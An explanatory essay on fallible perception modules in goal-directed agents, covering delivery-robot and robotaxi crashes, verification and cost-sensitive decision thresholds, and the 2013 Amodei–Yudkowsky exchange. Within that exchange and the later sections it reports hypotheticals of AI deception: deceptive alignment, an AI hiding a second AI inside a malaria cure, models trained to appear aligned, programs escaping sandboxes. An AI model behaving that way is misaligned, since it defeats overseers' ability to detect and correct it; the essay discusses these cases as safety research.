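# Whether a fallible perception module can be trusted inside a goal-directed AI

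## What a perception module does inside an agent

A perception module is the part of an agent that turns sensor data into a description of the world. A robot's sensor data are camera images, radar echoes and laser distance measurements, while a software agent that operates a computer mostly receives screenshots. The module passes this description to a planner, which compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. An agent with a planner is goal-directed because it chooses actions for their predicted outcomes.

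The best perception modules are neural networks. They are opaque, meaning that people cannot yet explain in detail what their learned parameters do, and they make mistakes. In 2013 Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky whether such a module is dangerous inside a goal-directed AI, or whether a capable agent would understand the module's limits and build a better one. The answer depends on how the agent's parts fit together, because that determines what happens to a mistake after the module outputs it.

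### The cycle

At any moment the world is in some state $s$: where the cars are, how fast they are moving, what colour the traffic light is. The agent has no direct access to $s$. What it has is an observation $o$, the readings from its sensors. From $o$ (usually together with the last few seconds of readings) the perception module computes a state estimate $\hat{s}$, its best description of the world, with or without a stated confidence. The planner then goes through the available actions. For each action $a$ it predicts which new states $s'$ might follow and how probable each one is, and a utility function $U$ assigns every such state a number for how good it would be. Weighting the utilities by the probabilities gives the action's expected utility:

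$$EU(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid \hat{s}, a)\, U(s')$$

The planner picks the action with the highest value. The action changes the world, the sensors produce a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts from arg max, the mathematical notation for "the option with the highest score", as the simplest model of optimisation, and then surveys what it leaves out. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Even a perception module that works perfectly therefore produces an $\hat{s}$ that omits most of $s$.

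The formula uses the estimated state $\hat{s}$, but the result of the agent's action depends on the true state $s$. A planner can therefore calculate correctly and still choose a terrible action if its estimate of the road is wrong.

### A robot at the kerb

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. Its perception module reports one number, $p$, the probability that the way is clear, and its planner chooses between crossing now and waiting. Crossing a clear road has a utility of +1, waiting has a utility of 0, and driving out in front of a vehicle has a utility of −1000. At $p = 0.9995$ the expected utility of crossing is 0.9995 − 0.5, or about +0.5, so the robot crosses. At $p = 0.99$ it is 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so the robot waits.

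The utilities are invented, but the set-up is close to that of working machines. *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017) describes a robot with almost exactly this module. People labelled laser and radar recordings from the roadside, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) learned from them to predict when crossing was safe. The module is still needed at a traffic light because, according to *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018), recognising the light is itself hard and a green signal does not guarantee that the junction is safe.

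Starship, which has several thousand delivery robots around the world, describes its policy in terms that fit the formula: "If in doubt, the robot will not cross." The robots cross only at points the company has already mapped. Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) reports that their sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about six and a half seconds, so the robot has little time to make an accurate estimate.

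### Kinds of perceptual error

Random noise is the mildest fault. For example, successive readings might put a car that is 40 metres away at 41, 38 and 40 metres. If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ readings shrinks the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the robot can often make the error negligible by looking for longer.

Averaging does not remove a steady bias, an error in the same direction every time. If a module underestimates the speed of every car after dark by ten per cent, every gap in the traffic will seem longer than it is. Clean glass similarly makes a robot overestimate the free space around it. In March 2026 two delivery robots in Chicago, from different companies, drove into glass bus shelters within two days of each other. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the roboticist Vijay Kumar explains that winter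 dirt makes the panes visible to the sensors and that rain can wash it off, making them transparent again. One robot had three internal sensors as backups for one another, but all three failed at once. Poor visibility was only part of the cause of the other crash, because a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter.

The module may also put an object in the right place but the wrong category. The planner predicts movement from category, so if the module labels a waiting cyclist as a parked bicycle, the planner will not allow for the cyclist setting off. Pärnamaa (2018), in *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate*, lists cases from Starship's own object detector, such as a person on a poster and a car reflected in a window. Some of the cases are hard to call errors, such as a trailer loaded with cars, which could count as one object or several. Apperceptive's *Computer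 vision is badly defined* makes the same point about buses. People supply the labels from which the network learns, and they have to decide somehow whether a drawing of a bus, or a picture of just its wheel, counts as a bus. The essay argues that many of the judgements that guide a human driver have no unambiguous right answer, which makes it hard to say what "accuracy" would mean.

The most dangerous case for a goal-directed system is probably confident error under distribution shift, when the conditions a module meets differ from those in which it learned or passed its tests. The network still produces a confidence score in unfamiliar conditions, and the score may be high. Pärnamaa's example is the sudden arrival of electric scooters on pavements, in front of a detector that has no class for them. The shift can be much less visible, as when a camera views ordinary street objects from a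 different position. *Is it safe to cross?* (2024) reports that a standard object detector, trained on 80 classes from a large photo collection, was inadequate from a robot's viewpoint on the pavement until researchers trained it further on pavement images.

In the running example, such an error means that the module reports $p = 0.9995$ while a bus is coming. The usual measure of how far to trust that number is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Something close to this happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, the date given in The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A Starship-built robot used by the delivery company Bolt drove onto a crossing against a red light at about six in the evening. According to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in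 Tallinn*, a bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured.

Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed a misread signal. According to his account in El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, it was dark, a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot waited. A light sensor had also not worked properly, and the absence of oncoming vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross. If the rule against crossing when in doubt was in force, the planner received too little indication of doubt. There was also no person there to question the robot's reading of the signal. Aaviksoo said in ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi* that with thousands of robots on the streets, a person cannot watch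 each one all the time.

### Testing and verification

Engineers test a recognition network by holding back some labelled examples, typically about a tenth, and counting how often the trained network gets them right. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, reports independent tests of the detector on 208,884 images, 202,712 of them showing pedestrians. The detector met its performance requirements on that data, though a child almost 80 metres away, only a few pixels tall, was still hard to locate precisely.

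The safety case lists these results under "verification", which is normal usage among safety engineers but can cause confusion. In the stricter sense, verification means showing by proof or analysis, and not only by trials, that a part meets a stated requirement. A good test score supports a statistical inference about further images from the same source, but it supports very little about images from elsewhere, so it can't be relied on under distribution shift. A proof would cover every input to which the requirement applies.

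A perception module is hard to verify partly because its requirements are hard to state. "The module detects every pedestrian" is a claim about all images that contain a pedestrian, and proving it requires defining that set in terms of pixels. A one-megapixel colour image can take $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ different values, a number more than seven million digits long. All of these arrays are technically images, as *CAMUS* (2019) observes, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for such a component "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The size of the networks also makes verification harder. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), which studies a camera network from the carmaker Audi, notes that such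 networks can have millions of neurons.

Some properties can be defined formally. For example, one can try to prove that a network's output stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof is useful, but a network that mistakes a child for a post may still pass if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered image.

Researchers have worked around the missing definition by substituting something else for it. *CAMUS* includes a simulator in the proof and counts as a pedestrian whatever the simulator draws when its settings call for one. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned decoder, a network that turns a description of a scene into an image, and checks the perception network over a whole region of such descriptions. The method can return the exact image that made a proof fail, but the guarantee from a successful proof is only as good as the decoder's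 images. Cheng and colleagues train an extra component on the network's late layers to recognise when an input has the relevant property, so that part of the specification is itself learned. *VERIFAI* specifies the whole system rather than the module, since "the car does not hit anything" is easy to write down, and then analyses the module inside a simulated loop of sensing and acting.

Modules that recognise everyday objects in camera images remain unverified partly because nobody yet knows how to write the theorem that verification would prove, except about a stand-in for the real world.

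### Separate modules and end-to-end training

The description so far separates the perception module from the planner, as driving systems traditionally did. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this design gives each part a clear objective and lets engineers more or less tell which part failed. But a detector may score well on a detection benchmark that has little to do with good planning, and it discards information that the planner could have used. Errors also carry over from one module to the next, a weakness that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes too.

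Pärnamaa writes that dozens of components in Starship's robots use the object detector's output, and that engineers had set each component's tolerance for misses and false alarms to suit the existing detector. A new detector with better average accuracy can therefore make the robot as a whole behave worse. It may do worse on large cars or output higher probabilities across the board, and the same value of $p$ then no longer means what the planner's settings assume.

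End-to-end training deals with this by adjusting all the parts together. The system proposes a path, and the training procedure compares it with what a good driver did. The procedure then propagates the error back through the planner into the perception layers, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the path. The perception layers thus learn to produce whatever information helps the driving. In the narrowest version, a single network maps camera images directly to steering commands.

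The term "end-to-end" has since become muddled. A car can have a distinct perception module and still learn end to end. Guan and colleagues point out that most current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate descriptions of the scene, and are end-to-end only in the sense that training ties every part to the final driving behaviour. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes a training strategy and not an architecture.

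Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for rare and complicated scenes, and a decoder that uses the output of both to generate the car's path. The parts pass information to each other as learned vectors, and training signals flow back through all of them. The system also produces explicit representations of objects and road features, partly so that software can check them while the car drives. A separate layer validates each proposed path. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same three parts.

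Tesla and Wayve advertise a single network instead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that such learning is displacing modular pipelines as the industry's main strategy. Lambert (2026) offers some support, reporting in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* that Wayve's system should reach Mercedes models within two years. But these systems differ less from modular ones than the marketing suggests. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram and suspects that every company will end up adding parts it can test separately. NVIDIA already plans to put two complete stacks in one car, a classical one and one built on a reasoning model, with an arbitration layer that chooses between their paths, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report of an industry summit. Nearly all of this evidence comes from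 companies with products to sell, but they agree on combining end-to-end learning with separate components. Delivery robots seem to be heading the same way. The Robot Report's *Serve Robotics acquires Vayu Robotics to enhance delivery robots* (2025) describes a firm that is combining large AI models with its existing autonomy software.

At the far end are multimodal models in which one network handles both perception and planning. *Is it safe to cross?* comes close. It still uses an object detector, but a vision-language model receives the street images and returns a safety score from 1 to 5 with its reasons, so one model does much of both the perception and the judgment. Agents that operate a computer commonly work this way too, taking a screenshot as input and producing a click or keystroke. Such a network still needs an equivalent of $\hat{s}$, because information about the road or the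 screen has to get from the pixels to the action. But that equivalent is spread over internal activations, and no engineer decided where perception stops and planning starts. If the agent clicks "Delete" because it misread the button as "Download", it has made a clear category error, but there is no list of objects in which to find the error unless the model happened to write down what it detected.

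## The 2013 discussion between Amodei, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky

Amodei raised his question on 27 October 2013, at a meeting about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. Amodei was then a postdoc in biophysics at Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell also took part. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript before publishing it, so the wording is not always exact. The accompanying summary (MIRI, 2014) lists twelve disagreements but not the exchange about perception, possibly because Yudkowsky conceded much of the point.

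MIRI wanted to learn how to build a "Friendly AI", its term for a superhumanly capable AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky thought such a system must be designed for safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared it to autopilot software, which engineers structure quite differently from a program that only has to solve a problem with little design effort. Steinhardt wasn't convinced, because he thought this was a matter of degree and that more technical work on safety lets people add it later.

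### Amodei's question

Amodei applied Steinhardt's doubt to perception. Nobody had designed the perceptual systems of the time with safety in mind or could say exactly what went on inside them, but he was sceptical that an AI using them would necessarily be dangerous. He could see how a perceptual error might give the AI a wrong model of the world and lead it to do something unexpected. Still, he thought it "really likely" that an AI with such a module could understand the module's limitations and "could build modules like that itself".

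Understanding a module's limits and building a new module are separate abilities, and understanding is of more immediate use to the delivery robot at the kerb. If its planner included the information that the module misreads signals in front of lit billboards, the robot could wait, using the same camera and network. The prediction about building is more ambitious, though "modules like that" strictly refers only to equivalent modules, not better ones.

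He then gave a hypothetical example in which Google, within 10 or 20 years, builds and sells a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, and customers use it to fly planes and steer robots. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting this system into a Friendly AI, or whether its statistical, neural-network-like workings would already make it unsafe.

### Yudkowsky's scale

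Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to use it, under certain conditions. He never set out a full scheme, but his remarks before and after this answer fit together as a scale, on which his worry depends mostly on what a part's output controls:

- Proof-finders worried him least. A valid proof is valid whatever produced it, so if the rest of the system checks each proof, the designers can ignore how the search works. His one exception was a proof-finder that is itself a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.
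- Statistical learners that only inform beliefs were acceptable too, and Google's vision module belongs here. His conditions were that people understand the learning algorithm reasonably well, that the learned parameters are separate from it, and that the module makes no policy decisions. He added that he wasn't sure one could do very much with it.
- Learners that produce policies made him more nervous. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. His example was a procedure that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times, without ever forming beliefs that somebody could examine separately.
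- Learners that govern self-modification, meaning changes the system makes to itself, scared him. An error there can alter the purpose of every later version. With another fifty years of research, he said, people might get useful output from such a thing.
- Evolving programs that nobody understands also alarmed him. He imagined that Google's vision system was really a "goop" of mutating programs, some of which occasionally escaped from the sandbox, and that Google sold only a frozen copy. He would be much more nervous about putting the original, still mutating, inside a Friendly AI.

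Amodei objected that Google would avoid the evolving goop for ordinary design reasons. Yudkowsky agreed that very few modern algorithms fit the description, except perhaps Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules of thumb.

The goop doesn't really belong on a scale of roles, since an evolved vision program would inform beliefs just as a statistical one does. Yudkowsky was also applying a second test, whether people understand the process that produces the part. A neural network passes it in a limited sense, because people understand the training algorithm, though not the parameters it produces. That was enough for him in 2013, but he considered the opacity a drawback. He argued later in the conversation that if the programmers can say only that the system recognised the last thousand cats, it has more ways to fail that they won't foresee.

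He also limited his reassurance to the "present level of power". The algorithms of the time, run on a computer the size of the moon, would have worried him much more. He was also slightly wrong about the state of the field. He thought neural networks had lost out to methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, until Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". His reassurance therefore applied to systems that were much weaker than today's and that he believed were becoming easier to understand.

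The scale is also harder to apply now that fewer systems have a part that only informs beliefs. If a self-driving car is trained end to end, its perception layers are partly learning a policy. A computer-using agent built as a single network is entirely a policy learner, even if most of what the network does is perception. Yudkowsky's approval of Google's vision module does not extend to either system.

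### Freedom of means

The principle behind the scale is what Yudkowsky called freedom of means, the freedom to produce an output by any method that works. He said that a designer who starts with a Friendly AI architecture finds places in it where this freedom is harmless. The clearest example is the proof-finder, whose designers can leave the search unspecified only because another part of the system rejects bad proofs.

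Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about the opposite order, in which someone builds a capable system from whatever performs best and then tries to make the whole system friendly. That developer has no reason to expect every dangerous output to pass through a check. He allowed that individual pieces of such a system might be reusable inside a Friendly AI, but thought the overall architecture probably wasn't.

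A vision module is a harder case than a proof-finder because nothing in the agent can compare the state estimate $\hat{s}$ with the true state $s$. Steinhardt suggested a middle ground, saying that one can treat a part as a black box without taking its output "as fiat". The delivery robot's planner would then treat the module's $p$ as one piece of evidence about whether the road is clear, and combine it with a map and a second sensor.

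Amodei and Yudkowsky both accepted an opaque perception module, so they disagreed less than the opening of the exchange suggests. Amodei expected the AI to handle the module's flaws by understanding them. Yudkowsky relied on designers deciding in advance what the module's output could affect. His approach seems easier to act on, because designers can follow it before anyone knows how well the AI understands itself.

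### Whether an unsafe AI would work

Steinhardt objected to the example of the policy that had worked thousands of times. He said that a system that takes things blindly, without analysing how robust they are, might well be unfriendly, but it also "just wouldn't function". Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to believe this, but that human brains are also just what worked in the past, and they function even though they break all the time. Steinhardt answered that brains survive damage well because practically no decision comes from one localised source. The robot at the kerb lacks that protection if it bases its decision on a single number from a single module.

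Steinhardt also argued that even ordinary software faces a constantly changing world, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would have some robustness to spare, but he expected the step to superintelligence to change many things at once that had never changed before.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile. Once it has the means to produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei objected that such an AI has "a very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky replied that its model was fine. He said the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and the programmers were mistaken about what it was pursuing.

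Amodei then asked how often a changed situation could corrupt an AI's model of the world without crippling the AI. Yudkowsky thought this would be rare, because he expected a drastic error either to be corrected by experience or to make the AI useless. He said he wasn't afraid of failures in the world model. Amodei suggested the case of an AI trained inside a game whose hard-coded assumptions nobody had noticed, but Yudkowsky said it didn't sound "very world-ending".

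Amodei's point was that if this sort of mistake stops many potentially world-ending AIs before they can threaten anyone, there may be "some correlation" between an AI being safe and actually working. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the correlation exists only because an AI has to work to be safe. He denied that "to actually work it has to be safe".

A small calculation shows how much this concedes. If every safe design works, then

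$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{works}) = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{works})}$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 possible designs 100 work and one is safe. Finding out that a design works raises the probability that it is safe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The correlation is real, and 99 of the 100 working designs are still unsafe. ("Safe" has to mean something like "reliably does good" here, since a broken AI is harmless too.)

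Amodei needs the stronger claim that the flaws that make an AI dangerous are mostly the same ones that stop it from working. This is fairly plausible for perception. A driving module that misses half the cars will never get past testing, and Yudkowsky himself said that his worries about superintelligence did not come from inaccurate models of the world. The claim is much less plausible for goals, the subject of most of the disagreement that day, because an AI can pursue a bad goal very competently.

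But the standard of danger in this part of the conversation was the end of the world, and a perception module can be untrustworthy without being nearly that dangerous. Starship's robots work well enough for everyday deliveries, yet the Tallinn accident still happened. Everyday success is good evidence against frequent errors, but much weaker evidence against errors that need an unusual combination of circumstances, as the one in Tallinn did.

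Steinhardt later took seriously a possibility that is hard to reconcile with "just wouldn't function". In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), he works through a thought experiment about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that serves some other goal it will pursue later. Such a model would function well, at least until it stopped cooperating. Steinhardt says he usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments, but that thinking about how new abilities emerge in larger systems removes part of his scepticism.

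### Amodei on opacity since 2013

Transparency, meaning how well people can see why an AI does what it does, came up repeatedly at the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei, who was more hopeful about transparency, called this the "linchpin point" of the whole debate. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs a malaria cure and hides a second, small AI inside it under a harmless label, Amodei was surprised at the idea that a printout of the first AI's internal state and predictions wouldn't reveal the plan. Yudkowsky thought researchers had always found algorithms that work, tried to interpret them, and used them anyway if that proved too hard, and he expected them to continue doing so.

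By 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and wanted more research on transparency and on inputs chosen to make a system fail, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). He thought this work would attract too little investment because much of its value was long-term.

Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, goes much further. He describes generative AI systems as opaque in a way that ordinary software never is, and traces many of their risks to that opacity. Developers can't predict harmful behaviour they never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. Amodei expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, and calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, with a good chance of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power as well as more ordinary weaknesses.

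The 2025 essay is about a different kind of system, so it does not reverse Amodei's 2013 view. The opaque part discussed in 2013 was a vision module inside an AI that people had otherwise designed, while the essay is about models that are opaque throughout, including whatever in them corresponds to a planner. Yudkowsky had been nervous about learned policies all along, so a person could consistently agree with his scale, Amodei's original doubt and the later essay. Amodei neither withdraws the 2013 view nor says that an opaque vision module makes an agent dangerous. His account of vision networks is fairly favorable. Between 2014 and 2020 researchers found interpretable neurons in them, such as a car detector that responds to wheels below the body of a car. The tangling of many concepts in the same neurons turned out to be much worse in language models.

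Amodei's estimate of the difficulty changed. In 2013 he doubted that there was a "wide, yawning gap" between the field's habits and the transparency that safety needs. In his 2025 essay, he reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features (interpretable combinations of neurons) in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

He also trusts good behaviour less. He writes that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit in particular, and that training might reward a model for appearing aligned when it isn't. He therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a held-out test set and avoid training on its results. This is a clear retreat from the suggestion that making a system work and making it safe go together, at least for systems capable of deceit.

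One passage bears directly on perception modules. Amodei says that opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully set the limits of its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. This argument doesn't depend on the AI having hidden goals or being deceitful, so it applies to a network that reports whether the road is clear. In 2013 he had expected the AI itself to understand the module's limits, but in 2025 he wants people to understand them. AI already helps people do this, since Anthropic uses models to label the features it finds. That is a modest version of what he predicted in 2013, except that the results are for human readers.

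Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach the MRI standard within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is less encouraging about the feature maps behind some of that optimism. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results, features that had looked clear turned out to be vague, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. The field has since moved to a wider mix of techniques, and the author finds it exciting again.

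Amodei was still writing about this theme in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He wrote that AI was starting to take on this role across the industry, which is close to the self-modification that had scared Yudkowsky in 2013. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

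## How the decision sets the cost of an error

In his 2025 essay, Amodei worried that a few mistakes by an opaque system could do great harm. How much harm a perception error does depends on the decision that uses the estimate. If the delivery robot fails to detect a bus when it is about to cross the road, the error can cause a crash, but the same error does no harm while the robot is waiting for some other reason. For simple decisions, one can calculate the harm.

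### The threshold for stopping

Let $q$ be the probability that there is an obstacle, so that $q = 1 - p$ in the earlier example of the robot at the kerb. Going when there is an obstacle costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, stopping when the way is clear costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of going is then $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$ and the expected cost of stopping is $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Stopping is cheaper when

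$$q\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a needless wait and a crash were equally bad, the robot should stop when an obstacle is more likely than not. For this robot, a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, so it should stop when the probability of an obstacle is above 1/1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent. When a crash is already much worse than a wait, making it ten times worse lowers this threshold about tenfold.

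In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general version and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. If engineers count a crash as a loss of 1,000 and an avoided crash as a gain of 1,000, they count the same crash twice and set the threshold half as high as it should be.

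A module that outputs only "clear" or "blocked" has already applied a threshold, and standard learning methods that maximise accuracy implicitly use 50 per cent. Elkan therefore recommends learning probabilities from the data as they are and applying the costs of errors afterwards. The probabilities also have to reflect how common obstacles are where the robot works. If half the training images contained an obstacle but only one street image in a hundred does, Elkan's formula corrects a reported probability of 90 per cent to about 8 per cent. The formula assumes that only the proportion of obstacles has changed, not what they look like.

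A false alarm can cause a collision as well as a delay. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), from General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, covers 1,194 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist came up quickly behind them. The US road safety regulator had received three reports of rear-end collisions after such braking. A designer who sets $C_{\text{false}}$ close to zero because stopping seems safe will get a car that brakes too readily and risks being hit from behind.

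### Two detectors

Suppose engineers test two detectors on 10,000 frames, 100 of which contain an obstacle, and the robot stops whenever its detector raises an alarm.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles missed | 60 | 5 |
| False alarms | 40 | 295 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 100 | 300 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 60,040 | 5,295 |

Detector A is better when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but detector B is better once a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy is a poor guide here because obstacles are so rare that a detector which never raised an alarm would also be 99 per cent accurate.

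A planner can limit the damage if it treats A's output as evidence, as Steinhardt suggested in 2013, instead of as a command. When A raises no alarm, the chance of an obstacle is still 0.6 per cent, six times the robot's threshold. A planner that used this probability would stop at every frame, at a cost of 9,900. That is much lower than 60,040, but the robot would never cross a road. When B raises no alarm, the chance of an obstacle is only 0.05 per cent, so the robot can go.

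In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved that one information source is at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the errors cost, exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. "Garbled" means that one could reproduce the second source's reports by adding random noise to the first source's reports, without looking at the world again. A sharp photograph is better than a blurred copy in this sense, because anyone with the sharp one could make the blurred one from it.

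Neither detector is equivalent to the other with random errors added. Ignoring some of B's alarms at random could reduce its correct alarms from 95 to 40, the same as A's, but would leave about 124 false alarms, compared with A's 40 false alarms. Adding random alarms to A until it caught 95 obstacles would produce more than 9,000 false ones. Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that A is better for some decisions and B is better for others. Most pairs of real perception modules are probably like this, and for such pairs, which one is better depends on the decision.

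### Declining to decide

The robot may have a third option, such as calling a remote operator. Chow's rule, from 1970, applies when declining to answer has a fixed cost $c$ and an error costs 1. The system should decline whenever its best answer has an expected cost above $c$. An example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets $c$ to 0.2, so the system answers "yes" above 80 per cent, "no" below 20 per cent, and declines in between. The system doesn't need very precise probabilities, since 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same answer.

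The same reasoning applies when the costs are unequal. Suppose calling an operator who is always right costs the robot 0.1. Calling is better than going if $1000q > 0.1$, and better than stopping if $1 - q > 0.1$. The robot should therefore go when $q$ is below 0.01 per cent, stop when $q$ is above 90 per cent, and otherwise call. The threshold for going is about a tenth of what it would be without the operator.

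*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only if the system knows the probabilities exactly, which it never does in practice. This matters most near the low threshold, where the robot needs the module's stated confidence to be accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

### Looking again, and actions that cannot be undone

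The robot can also take a second look. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 per cent, so the robot should wait, at an expected cost of just under 1. It then checks with detector B, whose errors are assumed to be independent of those in the first look. If B raises no alarm, $q$ falls to about 0.03 per cent and the robot can go. Averaged over B's two possible results, the expected cost falls to about 0.28, so the second look is worth up to about 0.7.

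A second look with detector A would be worth nothing, because the robot would wait whatever the result. Even if A raised no alarm, $q$ would fall only to 0.3 per cent, which is still high enough for the robot to wait. Information is valuable only if some possible result would change the action. The economic theory of the value of information dates to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

Checking before acting is more valuable when the action can't be undone. A robot that waits can still cross a second later, but it can't undo driving in front of a bus. It should therefore compare going now with checking first. At $q = 0.05$ per cent, the $p = 0.9995$ of the original example, the simple threshold allows the robot to go, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it checks with B first, the expected loss is about 0.05 plus the loss from the delay. Going at once is right only if the loss from the delay is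 more than about 0.45, nearly half the loss from giving up the crossing. For a car already moving at speed, the loss may well be that large, because the distance to the obstacle is shrinking.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise's software had to make a choice of this kind in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, moved off again less than a tenth of a second later, and dragged her about 20 feet.

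The engineering firm Exponent analysed the causes for Cruise, which included the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). After any collision, the software estimated where on the car the impact had occurred, using the positions of tracked objects just before it. Just before this collision, the laser sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the frontal impact as a side impact.

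The software chose its response based on that classification. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less severe response, the "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on. It stopped for good only after resistance from the trapped woman's body made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction.

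The software had also stopped reliably recognising her as a pedestrian shortly before the impact. According to Exponent, this didn't change what the car did afterwards, because the collision software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. The error that caused the harm was about which side of the car she was on. That error might hardly affect the score on most detection benchmarks, although failing to recognise a pedestrian would count as a serious error.

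Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) gives the same cause for the pullover. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An error that rare has almost no effect on average accuracy, so engineers will notice it only if they consider the harm it can cause.

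In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent reading of the company's reports, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was pulling over. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. If so, the company gave a lot of weight to $C_{\text{false}}$, the cost of standing still for no reason. If dragging a person is even 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few seconds, the car should have moved only if the chance of someone being underneath was below 0.1 per cent. It had just hit something that its software presumed might be a person. If it had waited, it could still have pulled over later.

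### Scoring perception by its effect on planning

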